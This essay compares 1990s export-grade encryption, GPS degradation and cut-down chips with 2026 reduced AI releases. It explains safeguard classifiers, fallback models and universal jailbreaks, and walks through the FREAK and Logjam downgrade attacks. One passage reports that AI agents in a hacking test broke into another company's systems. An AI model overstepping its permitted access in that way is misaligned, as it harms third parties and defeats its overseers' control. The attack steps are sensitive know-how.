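# Deliberately weakened export versions of technologies and what they suggest about reduced AI releases

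## What a deliberately weakened version is

A deliberately weakened version of a technology is a product or service that its owner has made less capable for some users than the full version. In the 1990s, American companies exported encryption software with 40-bit keys, which an outsider with enough computers could break, and sold software with longer keys at home. Until May 2000, the US military added an error to the GPS signal that civilians received. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, made less capable versions of some of its chips so that it could sell them in China. In June 2026, the AI developer Anthropic offered the public a model that routes cybersecurity requests to a weaker model, while a small group of network defenders got the same model without that restriction.

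All of these arose from much the same problem. The owner wanted wide use, because it brought in money or made the technology a standard, but the owner or its government feared what a few of the users would do with the full version. Withholding the technology from everyone would have meant giving up the benefits of wide use. Releasing a weakened version is a bet that some level of capability will meet ordinary users' needs without meeting those of dangerous users. The bet fails if dangerous users can restore the full capability, or if both groups need the same thing.

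Dual-use technology has both peaceful and harmful uses, which often depend on the same capability. Anthropic gave an example when it launched Claude Fable 5. Its researchers had tested whether the underlying model could predict how a genetic change affects the assembly of the outer shell of a virus used to carry gene therapies. The model did better than software built specially for proteins. The same skill could help somebody design a dangerous virus. Weakening it would hinder people developing gene therapies as well as attackers, so an owner in this position has to decide who gets access as well as which capabilities to weaken.

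Governments that worry about dual-use technology leaving the country use export controls, which forbid sending it to foreign countries or persons without a licence. A licence is the government's permission for a particular sale or kind of sale. The rules often set a numerical limit, such as a maximum key length or chip speed, so a manufacturer that wants to keep its foreign customers can build a version that falls just under it. The weakened encryption products and chips came about in this way. Because the company wanted to sell and it was the government that worried about how the technology might be used, the company had an incentive to weaken its product only as much as the rule required. With GPS, and at first with AI models, a single owner wanted to release the technology, worried about how it might be used, and set its own limit.

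An owner can also leave the technology at full strength and approve users individually. According to eNCA's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Google withheld its model Gemini 4 Argon from the public for the time being and gave it only to vetted cybersecurity experts. Ordinary users did not get even a weakened version at that point. In practice, owners tend to combine the two methods, giving most users a weakened version and approved users the full one.

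### Where the weakness sits

The weakness can be built into the product itself, as with a short encryption key or a slower link between chips. After the sale, the seller cannot strengthen or further weaken the product as fears about the technology change. The buyer can also study it for as long as they like and look for ways to compensate for the weakness.

GPS was different because the weakness was in the signal, which the US military continued to control. The military could change or remove the error at any time for every civilian receiver on Earth at once. But because everyone received the same signal, the error degraded the service for friends and enemies alike, except those with special receivers that could undo it.

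AI developers mostly weaken a model by adding a layer around an unchanged core. The core is the model's weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without its developer and train it further. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download and alter. The large American developers generally keep the weights of their most capable models to themselves and let customers send in requests. This makes a layer possible because every request has to pass through a system that the developer controls.

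The layer's main component is the safeguard classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests to a model and the model's answers, and blocks those it scores as dangerous. Anthropic's policy page (2026) still describes the design that the company planned in October 2024. Classifiers score the user's input and the model's answer, updating the answer's score with each new token (a word or piece of a word) so that the system can intervene before the answer is complete. In the slower checks that follow, a model that needs little compute scans the traffic and passes anything suspicious to a stronger model for closer review. Partners can get looser settings if the company has vetted their trustworthiness and the benefit of their intended use.

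When a classifier blocks Fable 5 from answering, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user receives a notice of the switch. Anthropic also sells Fable 5's underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards lifted. It reported that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involve no fallback, and that in those sessions Fable 5 performs effectively the same as Mythos 5. A cut-down chip, by contrast, has a slower link for every task.

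The drawback of this arrangement is that a person who gets past the classifier is using the full version. By contrast, a person who cracks a message protected by a short key has read only that message, and anyone using the software still has weak encryption. Theft of the weights would be worse still. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) warns that the release or unauthorised modification of weights may allow the removal of any safeguards "trained into or deployed with the model". Even a weakness trained into the model itself may therefore not last once other people hold the weights, whereas the buyer of a chip cannot retrain the silicon.

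### Weakened versions and merely older ones

A deliberately weakened version is one from which somebody has removed capability. Companies often sell last year's product beside this year's, usually for less money, and people don't think of the older one as sabotaged, because it never had the newer capabilities. A rough test is whether the product would exist in the same form if no one had feared its misuse.

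Some releases pass the test in only some respects. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 while holding back a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general use. Opus 4.7 was less capable across the board, which by itself made it an ordinary lesser product. But Anthropic had also deliberately weakened it, by experimenting during training with efforts to "differentially reduce" its cyber capabilities (lower them more than its other capabilities) and by adding safeguards that block high-risk cybersecurity requests. Anthropic also wanted to try the safeguards on a less dangerous model before relying on them for a stronger one. Opus 4.8 is a plainer case. It could serve as the fallback in Fable 5 without being weakened itself, yet the combination of the two is a weakened version of Mythos 5.

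Older products and deliberately weakened ones provide different evidence. If a country can buy only old chips and falls behind, its lag mostly reflects how fast chips improve. Only cases of deliberate weakening can show whether weakening holds people back. An older product also has no suppressed capability for a skilled buyer to recover.

### Why an AI developer might release a reduced model

The large AI developers have published rules for such decisions, called frontier safety frameworks, which set out what a developer will do when a model reaches set levels of dangerous capability. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research group that tests AI models, lists twelve of these frameworks, including those of Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia as well as the leading laboratories.

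The frameworks are based on capability thresholds, which describe what a model could do or help somebody do. For example, a model meets OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and write working attacks on them without human help. Google calls its thresholds critical capability levels, and sets alert thresholds slightly below them so that a model does not cross a critical level unnoticed between rounds of tests.

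The earliest framework, Anthropic's policy of September 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next threshold, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0 replaced that policy in February 2026. The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research.

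Whether this argument is right depends on how rivals would respond to a pause, and Anthropic concedes that the situation has not yet arisen. Every developer can also make the same argument about every other. Anthropic still promises to delay if it has, or will soon have, a model that could automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It would delay for as long as it needs to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It says it would also strongly consider pausing in other circumstances.

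A developer can release a reduced model instead of choosing between full release and a halt. The 2026 texts leave plenty of room for this because they base the decision on residual risk, the risk that remains after the developer has added its protections, so a dangerous capability does not by itself rule out a release. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a model whose residual risk is too high "is not deployed unless additional mitigation measures are implemented". OpenAI (2026) published that document in May to show how it meets Californian and European law, and kept its older *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation of its approach. Under the older framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model at its "High" threshold until the risks are "sufficiently minimized".

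Google allows external deployment once the responsible internal body finds the residual risk acceptable, and it notes that "small scale and private deployments may pose substantially less risk" than public ones. Anthropic comes closest to describing two versions of one model. For models that could help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons, its planned protections include classifiers and "access controls for trusted users with exemptions to classifier guards". The table of thresholds that lists these protections has no row for cyberattacks, so Anthropic's 2026 limits on cybersecurity requests do not follow from any threshold in it.

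All of this leaves much to the developer's judgement. Google admits that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". It also considers what other companies already offer, and reasons that its own release adds little risk if a rival's public model is as capable and has weaker safeguards. This calculation is fair, but it means one careless release can lower the standard for everybody else. Anthropic cites this kind of race as its reason for not binding itself alone. It requires approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, when such a comparison with rivals plays a major part in a decision to go ahead.

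A reduced release also doesn't always replace a halt. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, announced that Astra was the first model the company had placed at the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI had already paused some frontier training for two weeks, after AI agents taking a hacking test broke into another company's systems, and had held back certain larger training runs for longer. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also preparing a new version of its *Preparedness Framework*. After these steps, OpenAI planned to release Astra to general users but open advanced cybersecurity work at first to a small group of testers.

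OpenAI needed both measures because they address different dangers. Limits on the public version guard against malicious customers. They don't stop a model from taking unauthorised actions of its own, which OpenAI points out can happen during internal development, before there are any customers.

### Five questions for every case

We can compare a radio signal with a chip or a chatbot by asking five questions about each. How large was the gap between the weakened and the full version? Whom did the owner want to hold back? How long did the gap hold them back? What ended it? What harm remained afterward?

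The gap between the full and weakened versions can be hard to measure, even for technologies with standard units. Encryption has key length in bits, GPS has error in metres, and chips have the rate at which they exchange data, but cutting the figure named in a rule may remove a much larger or smaller share of what a user needs. AI models have no agreed unit, and test scores can mislead because better tools and prompting may later draw more out of the same model. OpenAI therefore treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

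A description of a weakened version has to specify whom the owner wanted to hold back. Anthropic has one threshold for weapons-makers with an undergraduate science degree and another for teams with millions of dollars and recent PhDs, and a barrier that stops the first group may only delay the second. The barrier may also stop people the owner didn't intend to hold back. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers cautiously enough that they catch some harmless requests, and at launch most biology and chemistry questions went to the fallback model, regardless of who asked them.

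A weakened version stops working once the people it targeted can get much the same capability some other way, which may happen years before the owner drops the rule behind it. With Fable 5, Anthropic does not claim that it can prevent every universal jailbreak, a method of getting past the safeguards across the board. It aims to make any that remain so slow and costly that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale.

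The lesson of a case also depends on why the restriction ended. An owner may lift a restriction because the danger has passed, because customers have found a way round it, or because a foreign rival now sells something better, and official announcements do not always make clear which reason applied. Harm from a restriction can also appear years after it is lifted. In 2015, some web servers still accepted the short export keys of the 1990s.

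## Export-grade encryption in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a number, and a key of n bits has 2^n possible values because each bit is a 0 or a 1. If the scrambling method has no flaw, an eavesdropper has to use brute-force search, trying one key after another until the message makes sense.

A 40-bit key has 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values. A brute-force search tries them one by one and on average finds the right key halfway through. Each extra bit doubles the work. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977 for its unclassified data, has a 56-bit key. The 16 extra bits multiply the work by 2^16, or 65,536, so equipment that can try every 40-bit key in an hour needs about seven and a half years to try every 56-bit key. Trying every 128-bit key would take the same equipment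 2^88 hours, which is too long for any conceivable brute-force search to succeed.

These figures apply to symmetric ciphers, which use the same key to encrypt and decrypt. Web browsers also used RSA, a public-key system, to pass the symmetric key between computers. Anyone can encrypt with a published RSA key, but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt. An attacker can find the private key by splitting a large number into its prime factors, which is much faster than trying every possible key, so RSA keys have to be many times longer than symmetric ones. In 1999 a team broke a 512-bit RSA key with 292 machines and a Cray supercomputer. The factoring took 5.2 months, according to *Brute force attacks on cryptographic keys*, Clayton's survey of public code-breaking efforts.

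### How the limit came to be 40 bits

US law treated encryption as a munition, and exporters needed the State Department's approval. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, assessed how each export would affect that work. The government had been loosening the rules since 1983, one product category at a time. But Reason's *Code Words* (1992) argued that the NSA had used 40-year-old regulations to shut American companies out of foreign markets, which provided more than half their sales, and had blocked exports of antivirus software.

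In 1992 the Software Publishers Association, a trade group, reached an agreement with the NSA under which the State Department would let companies export mass-market programs that used RC2 or RC4 with 40-bit keys. Both were symmetric ciphers from RSA Data Security. Garfinkel's *NSA allows encryption* reported that critics were already warning that such short keys would "promulgate a false sense of security".

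The fullest account of the rules is *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), by a National Research Council committee that advised the US government and whose members mostly had security clearances. A program that met the 1992 conditions moved from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods, where it needed only one review. The conditions limited the symmetric key to 40 bits and any RSA key used to exchange it to 512 bits. The program could not run the same data through both ciphers, and it had to prevent users and other programs from changing the encryption or the key length. The State Department checked the product by sending the company a test message and a key, then comparing the result with the correct answer.

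The committee found no technical reason for choosing 40 bits and thought the number was most likely a political compromise. Many people outside government assumed that the NSA would let a product leave the country only if the agency could easily break it. Nobody had published an estimate of which foreign users a 40-bit limit would expose, or of how long 40-bit encryption would keep out other eavesdroppers.

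### Domestic and international editions

Netscape, whose browser dominated the early web, designed its security protocol, SSL, with a weak mode for export. According to Adrian's *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography*, the 40-bit mode in SSL's second version started with a longer key but sent all but five bytes of it unencrypted, so an eavesdropper had to guess only those 40 bits. The weaker mode saved users almost no computing, because encrypting with 128 bits takes hardly more than encrypting with 40.

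Netscape sold a boxed edition in the United States and Canada that could use 128-bit RC4, but the edition it offered for download had to meet the export limit because foreigners could download it too. Downloading was much more convenient than buying a box, and the National Research Council found that the weaker edition was far more common even in the United States. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit module, which American customers could replace with a stronger one. The Council's committee expected that many would not bother.

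Writing two versions of the encryption code was fairly cheap, but marketing, manufacturing and supporting two products for years afterward cost more. Companies therefore had a reason to sell the export version everywhere, although no law limited what they could sell at home. Even the FBI told the committee that export controls may have slowed the spread of encryption inside the United States.

### The public breaks

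In July 1995 the programmer Hal Finney posted a recording of an encrypted Netscape session, in which he had sent an order form with a made-up name and address, and challenged others to read it. Damien Doligez, a researcher at the French institute INRIA, ran a brute-force search on about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers. He found the key in eight days, after trying slightly more than half of the possibilities. Clayton gives his average speed as 850,000 keys a second. At that speed, trying all 1.1 trillion keys would have taken just under 15 days. Another team, working independently, broke the same message at almost the same time.

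Netscape replied that the effort had decrypted only one message. It put the cost of the computing at about $10,000, according to *WhiSSLing in the Dark* (1995), a news report, and said there were cheaper ways to steal a credit card number. Doligez thought the technical implications were "almost zero", since experts already knew that such a search was possible. The cost soon fell. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology repeated Doligez's result in eight days on a single $83,000 graphics computer, whose maker put the cost at $584 per session.

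A year later RSA Data Security offered prizes for breaking messages encrypted with keys of various lengths. Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, announced in *Last nail for US crypto export policy?* (Goldberg, 1997) that he had found the 40-bit key in just under three and a half hours. He had used about 250 of the university's idle machines to test 100 billion keys an hour. At that rate, testing every 40-bit key would take 11 hours and testing every 56-bit key would take about 82 years, so his success did not by itself show that a student could break DES.

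Volunteers broke 56-bit keys by pooling far more computers. The New York Times (1997) reported that a group called Bovine had recruited tens of thousands of people to run its program on idle machines and had broken a 56-bit key for the cipher RC5 in about 250 days. The same group, later known as distributed.net, then broke a DES key in 39 days.

Volunteer networks were too public to be much use to a spy or a thief. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, therefore set out to build a machine that one organisation could run in private. It wanted to refute American officials who said that breaking a DES message would take months on multimillion-dollar networks. The machine cost less than $250,000 and consisted of an ordinary personal computer connected to a large array of custom chips. In July 1998 EFF announced that the machine had found a DES key in 56 hours. Six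 months later, working with nearly 100,000 PCs, it broke another in 22 hours and 15 minutes, according to EFF's *Cracking DES*.

The last column of the table shows how long each search would have taken to try every key at the average speeds that Clayton and the National Research Council report.

| Date | Key | Machines | Time to find the key | Time for every key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 1995 | 40-bit RC4 | About 120 workstations and a few parallel computers | 8 days | 15 days |
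| January 1996 | 40-bit RC4 | One graphics computer | 8 days | 15 days |
| January 1997 | 40-bit RC5 | About 250 workstations | 3.5 hours | 11 hours |
| October 1997 | 56-bit RC5 | Tens of thousands of volunteers' machines | About 250 days | About a year and a half |
| Early 1998 | 56-bit DES | A volunteer network | 39 days | 44 days |
| July 1998 | 56-bit DES | EFF's machine | 56 hours | 9.4 days |

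EFF was lucky to find its key after testing only a quarter of the possibilities. A machine running at the same speed, 88 billion keys a second, could test every 40-bit key in about 12 seconds.

These breaks showed that anyone who relied on the export edition was exposed to students and hobbyists as well as to the NSA. They did not give foreign users stronger encryption.

### What key length would have been adequate

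In January 1996, seven cryptographers and computer scientists concluded in *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (Blaze, Diffie and colleagues, 1996) that 40-bit keys offered "virtually no protection". They estimated that a hobbyist using a $400 card with a reprogrammable chip could find a 40-bit key in five hours on average, at a cost of eight cents per key if the card ran continuously for three years. An agency with $10 million to spend on custom chips could find one in five thousandths of a second. Finding a 56-bit key would take a year and a half for someone with $10,000, but three hours with $300,000 worth of custom chips.

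The 1996 paper "Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security" recommended keys of at least 75 bits for data that needed protection at the time, and at least 90 bits for new systems. The extra bits allowed for 20 years of progress in computing. If the computing power that a given sum buys doubles every 18 months, it doubles a little over 13 times in 20 years. Each doubling cancels one bit of key length, so the paper added about 14 bits to the 75 and rounded up.

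IEEE's *Minimal key lengths for symmetric ciphers for commercial security* (1996) notes that the Business Software Alliance, an industry group with a stake in the answer, hired the seven, and that their report was apparently the product of a one-day meeting. They overestimated the attacker. EFF's machine cost slightly less than the $300,000 in their example and would have needed nearly five days to find an average DES key, about 38 times as long as the three hours they predicted. But because each additional bit doubles the work, an error of that size changes the necessary key length by only about five bits, too few to make a 40-bit key secure.

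### Ways round the limit

Foreign customers who wanted strong encryption could look for suppliers outside the United States. By March 1996, Trusted Information Systems, an American security company, had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide, including American ones. By the end of 1997, it had found DES in 281 foreign products. American companies also moved some of the work abroad. According to Green (2015), in *Attack of the week*, RSA Security hired foreign developers to write its encryption libraries because importing strong encryption was easier than exporting it. A company could also legally sell a program without encryption to a foreign partner, which would then add its own.

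Foreign encryption products were not necessarily secure. The National Research Council read the brochures and manuals of several and found serious faults. A British program accepted one-character keys. The manual for another foreign product gave "billbum" as a key that a user named Bill might choose. The council's committee did not believe comparable American products were better on average, and most buyers had no reliable way to tell good encryption from bad.

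Software was also hard to stop at the border. Philip Zimmermann wrote PGP, a free program for encrypting email with keys far too long for a brute-force search, and somebody else posted it to an internet newsgroup. By 1993 Zimmermann was the target of a criminal investigation into possible breaches of the export laws. When the Justice Department closed the case in January 1996 without charging him, PGP was one of the most widely used systems for secure email. Foreigners could also get the strong edition of Netscape's browser, because the download site's checks on where users were connecting from were easy to evade.

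Printed books were another way around the export controls. Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography* contained working source code, the human-readable instructions from which a computer can build a program. Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the government whether he could export it. The State Department allowed the book but ruled that a disk of the source code was a defence article and needed a licence (State Department, 1994). Cryptographers objected that terrorists could type in the code from the book.

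The National Research Council reconstructed a more reasonable argument for the ruling. Typing in the code takes effort and introduces mistakes, and a policy of denial depends on many such obstacles, none of which has to be decisive. This is a fair defence of delaying access, but only the first person has to do the work. Once someone has typed in the code and checked it, others can copy the result. PGP's supporters made such a copy in 1997 by taking its printed source code out of the United States and scanning it into a computer in Europe.

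Users who already had the export edition of Netscape's browser could modify it to use 128-bit encryption with Fortify, a free program by the Australian developer Farrell McKay. This was possible because Netscape had left the strong encryption code in the product and only blocked its use. The 1992 conditions required that no other program be able to change the encryption, but the State Department's test message could not detect such a weakness because it only confirmed that the approved cipher gave the right answer.

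The government exempted other customers from the limits. Companies could export encryption of any strength in products made only for banking or money transactions. Banks could usually also get licences for strong encryption in their other communications, and so could the foreign subsidiaries of American companies. The government accepted that the world's financial system needed protection, and when it wrote the exemption, banks bought most of the encryption on sale. The distinction between banks and other users became harder to maintain as shops and their customers began sending payments over the internet.

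### Lotus Notes and the NSA's share of the key

Lotus, which made the office communication program Notes, found a way to give foreign customers more protection against everyone except the US government. The company announced the design in January 1996. Its explanation, which circulated on a mailing list under the title *Re: Lotus Notes* (1996), described how the international edition of Notes encrypted a message:

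1. Notes chose a random 64-bit key and encrypted the message with it.
2. It took 24 of those 64 bits and encrypted them with an RSA public key that the US government had supplied.
3. It attached the result, called the Workfactor Reduction Field, to the encrypted message.

The NSA held the matching private key, so it could recover the 24 bits and had to search only the other 40, while everyone else had to search all 64. A product description that Cordian (1998) posted to another mailing list gave the difference as a factor of 2^24, so the government's search was about 16.8 million times easier. The North American edition had no such field.

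This was a real improvement on an ordinary 40-bit product for a foreign company worried about criminals or business rivals, but not for a foreign government worried about the NSA. It also created a new danger, because anyone who stole or worked out the NSA's one private key would gain the same advantage over every copy of the international edition. Washington Technology's *Lotus Breaks Cryptography Coalition* (1996) reported a prediction that foreign governments might also resist because their own agencies would face what one executive called "almost unbreakable 64-bit crypto", while the Americans could still read the messages.

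Lotus continued to oppose the export rules. Its design reduced the harm from private eavesdroppers, but customers had to trust the NSA with their messages and trust it to keep its key safe.

### How the limit ended

In 1996, the National Research Council recommended that the government make 56-bit DES easily exportable and relax the other controls gradually. It thought strong encryption would spread in the long run whatever the government did, but that keeping some controls would "buy time" for the intelligence agencies to adapt.

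In late 1996 President Clinton moved control of commercial encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Companies could now export 56-bit products in return for committing to develop key recovery, a system that would let the authorities obtain a key when they had legal permission. The government dropped that condition in 1998, after EFF had broken DES, a 56-bit cipher, in 56 hours and shown that it was no longer secure against a modestly funded attacker. Under the new policy a company could sell 56-bit products almost anywhere after one technical review, and the limit for public keys such as RSA's rose to 1,024 bits, according to FindLaw's *Summary of Encryption Policy Update*.

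According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, the administration announced in September 1999 that companies could export encryption with keys of any length to most customers, again after a technical review. The Commerce Department put this into force in January 2000 but kept the review, some reporting duties and the ban on sales to countries that the US government listed as sponsors of terrorism. In June 2002 its export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, extended the relaxed rules for weaker mass-market products to those with keys over 64 bits, following a 30-day review.

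Industry had complained throughout about lost sales. One company told the Software Publishers Association that the controls on DES had cost it a third of its revenue. Estimates for the whole industry varied widely. The Software Publishers Association cited a survey that found $160 million in known losses for 1993. Another industry group estimated that by 2000 American companies would be risking $3 billion to $6 billion in encryption sales each year, along with $30 billion to $60 billion in sales of related computer systems.

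The National Research Council could not determine the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100. A customer who bought from a foreign rival might have wanted longer keys or a lower price, and often didn't tell the losing company which. Some customers never asked an American company for a bid. The committee accepted a few hundred million dollars a year as a minimum and expected the market to grow. It worried more about the future, because a company that has built its operations around a foreign product rarely switches back.

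Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, challenged the export controls in court. He wanted to publish an encryption method called Snuffle along with its source code, but in 1992 the State Department classed the software as a defence article that he could not export without a licence. He sued in 1995, arguing that the licence requirement violated his right to free speech. In March 1996 another judge dismissed a similar suit by Karn, but in April Judge Marilyn Patel refused to dismiss Bernstein's case and held that source code counts as speech under the First Amendment. An appeals court panel ruled in his favour in May 1999. The full court agreed to hear the case again, but the government changed its rules before a final decision. The lawsuits increased the pressure on the government but did not settle whether the controls were constitutional.

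The repeal had several causes. The government's case for the limits weakened as breaks discredited 40-bit and then 56-bit keys, foreign companies sold alternatives, and the industry declined to adopt its plan for key recovery. Programmers left the export modes in web protocols after the repeal because some programs depended on them, as Princeton CITP's *FREAK Attack* recounts, and attackers could still exploit them in 2015.

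### Ordinary traffic and determined users

American officials wanted to delay the spread of strong encryption, though they never expected to keep it from everyone forever. They were particularly concerned about products that millions of people would use without thinking about the encryption. The National Research Council explained the government's interest in PGP by saying that two copies abroad were no threat to national security, but 20 million might be.

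Supporters of the controls pointed out that few foreign businesses used encryption and that much of the world's intercepted traffic was unencrypted. American companies made more than half of the world's information technology sales. A study by the Commerce Department and the NSA found no foreign-made general-purpose software with built-in encryption. The foreign products that critics counted were mostly separate security programs, which people use less because they are less convenient.

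Critics replied that low use abroad did not prove the controls worked. Few Americans used encryption either, although they were free to buy it at any strength. The committee agreed that lack of interest was probably part of the reason. But this comparison understates the effect of the controls, because they had also weakened products sold in the United States. Americans who downloaded Netscape's browser, for example, got 40-bit encryption by default.

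The export limit probably delayed strong encryption for ordinary traffic by several years. Netscape had a 128-bit browser by 1996 but could not offer it freely worldwide until 2000. Nobody outside the government knows how much more traffic the NSA could read as a result. The weaker encryption also exposed that traffic to others. Companies kept shipping products with 40-bit keys after 1995, when it was already clear that intelligence agencies were not the only ones who could break them.

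The limit hindered determined users much less. The National Research Council reported that some foreign targets of interest to the US government already used encryption that was practically unbreakable. Major powers made their own, which no limit on American exports could prevent. The council's committee guessed that hundreds of thousands of people had the skill to download strong encryption from the internet, so a terrorist group with one such member could get it without Netscape's or Microsoft's products.

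Between these extremes were small companies and poorer governments. They had secrets worth protecting but were less able to write their own encryption or judge others', so they tended to buy a finished product from a supplier they trusted. Limits on American products affected these customers most. Even they could escape the limits once a competent foreign company sold what they needed, and the longer the limits lasted, the stronger the incentive for such a company to enter the market.

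## How leftover export encryption endangered the web in 2015 and 2016

After January 2000, American companies no longer had to put 40-bit and 512-bit keys in their products to sell them abroad. Much of the web's software still kept the short keys as options, though hardly anyone expected to use them again. Between March 2015 and March 2016, researchers announced three attacks, named FREAK, Logjam and DROWN, that used these options to break connections between up-to-date browsers and well-known websites.

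### How a browser and a server agree on encryption

A secure web connection uses TLS, the successor to Netscape's SSL. The browser and the server begin with an exchange of messages called the handshake:

1. The browser sends a random number and a list of the cipher suites it supports. A cipher suite is a set of methods for exchanging a key and encrypting data.
2. The server picks a suite from the list. It replies with its choice, a random number of its own and a certificate containing its long-term public key.
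3. The two sides establish a shared secret. With RSA, the browser makes up the secret and encrypts it with the server's public key.
4. Both sides derive their encryption keys from the secret and the two random numbers. Each then sends a check value calculated from the secret and all the messages so far. If somebody has altered a message on the way, the values do not match and the connection ends.

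The export modes were extra cipher suites on the list, so a server that supported both export and strong suites could work with either the export or the domestic edition of a browser. If the browser and server both supported strong encryption, they were supposed to use it.

A downgrade attack makes two parties use a weaker mode than the strongest one they both support. The attacker controls some part of the network between them, such as a Wi-Fi hotspot, and alters the messages in which they choose a suite. The check values in step 4 are meant to expose these changes, but they depend on the shared secret. An attacker who can break the weak key before the handshake ends can therefore calculate the values each side expects.

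TLS 1.0, released in 1999, kept the export suites from SSL. Version 1.1 deprecated them, but the main TLS programs continued to support old suites so that they could still connect to older software, according to *A Messy State of the Union* (Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2017). According to Adrian, server operators followed the conventional advice to enable every cipher for compatibility. Email server operators also had reason to see a bad cipher as better than none, because mail servers that cannot agree on encryption often send messages unencrypted.

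Keeping the old modes also seemed safe. *Attack of the week* recounts that modern browsers no longer offered export suites, and experts believed that almost no servers did either. Even if a connection ended up with an export key, an attacker would still have to break it, which seemed like too much work to repeat for every connection.

### FREAK: 512-bit RSA keys

Beurdouche and colleagues found FREAK by sending TLS programs handshake messages in the wrong order. The TLS standard defines a separate message sequence for each kind of cipher suite, and programmers have to combine these sequences themselves. In many programs they had done so carelessly, so the programs accepted messages that belonged to a cipher suite not in use.

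One such message carried an export key. Under export RSA, a server with a long public key also sent a temporary 512-bit key, signed with the long one, and the browser encrypted the secret with the short key. A browser using ordinary RSA should have rejected this message. OpenSSL, a free TLS library used on much of the web and on Android phones, accepted it, and so did Apple's and Microsoft's own TLS software. The attack went as follows:

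1. The attacker intercepted the browser's request for ordinary RSA and asked the server for export RSA instead.
2. The server sent its signed 512-bit key. The attacker passed this on, and the browser used it in place of the long key.
3. The attacker, having split the 512-bit number into its prime factors, decrypted the shared secret.
4. With the secret, the attacker forged the check values and could then read or change everything on the connection.

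Factoring such a number took months in 1999. In 2015, Nadia Heninger of the University of Pennsylvania did it in about 7.5 hours on rented Amazon computers, for $104 per key. That was still much too slow to do during a handshake. But generating RSA keys takes computing time, and the popular web server Apache by default made one export key when it started and reused it until it shut down. An attacker could factor that key once and then attack connections to the server for days.

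Export RSA was also far more common than experts had thought. Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues at the University of Michigan scanned the internet daily and found that more than a third of servers accepted it. *Attack of the week* puts the figure at 36.7% of the 14 million sites with browser-trusted certificates. The share was lower among popular sites, about 12% according to Princeton CITP, which listed American Express, Bloomberg and Marriott among them.

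A connection was at risk only if the browser had the programming error too, as most mobile browsers and a majority of desktop browsers did. In the days after the announcement, a test page recorded 1.2 million visits and found about 18% of them vulnerable. Its visitors were not a representative sample, however, and browser makers were already sending out repairs. Some of the vulnerable visitors appeared to be using Firefox, which did not have the error. Antivirus software that did have it was probably intercepting their connections.

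FREAK exposed Americans with new phones as well as the foreigners whom the export rules had targeted, because a server that keeps a weak mode for foreign customers makes it available to everybody. The researchers demonstrated the attack on the NSA's public website by showing visitors an altered version of it. This did not reach any secrets, since the agency does not keep them on its public site, which an outside company, Akamai, delivered on its behalf. The sites of the White House and the tax authority were also vulnerable. So was the FBI's tip page, where a person sending a confidential tip had more to lose than a visitor to the NSA's site.

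### Logjam: 512-bit Diffie-Hellman

Logjam, an attack that researchers announced in May 2015, could work even against a browser with no programming errors. It targeted Diffie-Hellman, a method by which two parties create a shared secret without sending it.

For example, suppose the server announces two public numbers, the prime 23 and the base 5. It secretly picks 6, calculates 5^6 and sends the remainder after division by 23, which is 8. The browser secretly picks 15 and in the same way sends 19. The server then raises 19 to the power 6, the browser raises 8 to the power 15, and both divide by 23 to get a remainder of 2, which is their shared secret. An eavesdropper sees 23, 5, 8 and 19 but has to work out which power of 5 leaves a remainder of 8. This is the discrete logarithm problem, and with a large enough prime nobody knows a practical way to solve it on ordinary computers.

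Export Diffie-Hellman limited the prime to 512 bits. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) describes how an attacker could force that limit on a modern browser. The attacker alters the browser's request to ask for the export suite, and the server replies with a 512-bit prime. The attacker then changes the suite name in the reply back to ordinary Diffie-Hellman. The server's signature covers the prime and the other numbers but not the suite name. Because both suites use the same message format, the browser accepts the short prime as validly signed and continues the connection.

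The attacker still has to find the server's secret power. With the fastest known method, the number field sieve, most of the computation can be done before the attacker chooses a connection to break. This computation builds a table of the powers that produce small numbers. In the example, 5^2 leaves a remainder of 2, so the table entry for 2 is 2. Since 8 is 2 × 2 × 2, the power that gives 8 is 2 + 2 + 2, or 6, which is the server's secret. With a real 512-bit prime the table is enormous, but it depends only on the prime, so an attacker who has built it can use it against every connection that shares that prime.

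Adrian and colleagues took slightly over a week to build the table for one prime, using about 89,000 hours of processor time spread over many machines. After that, a single server could find the secret behind an individual connection in a median of 70 seconds (range 34 to 206). By 2017, better software and hardware had cut the time to build a table to about two days.

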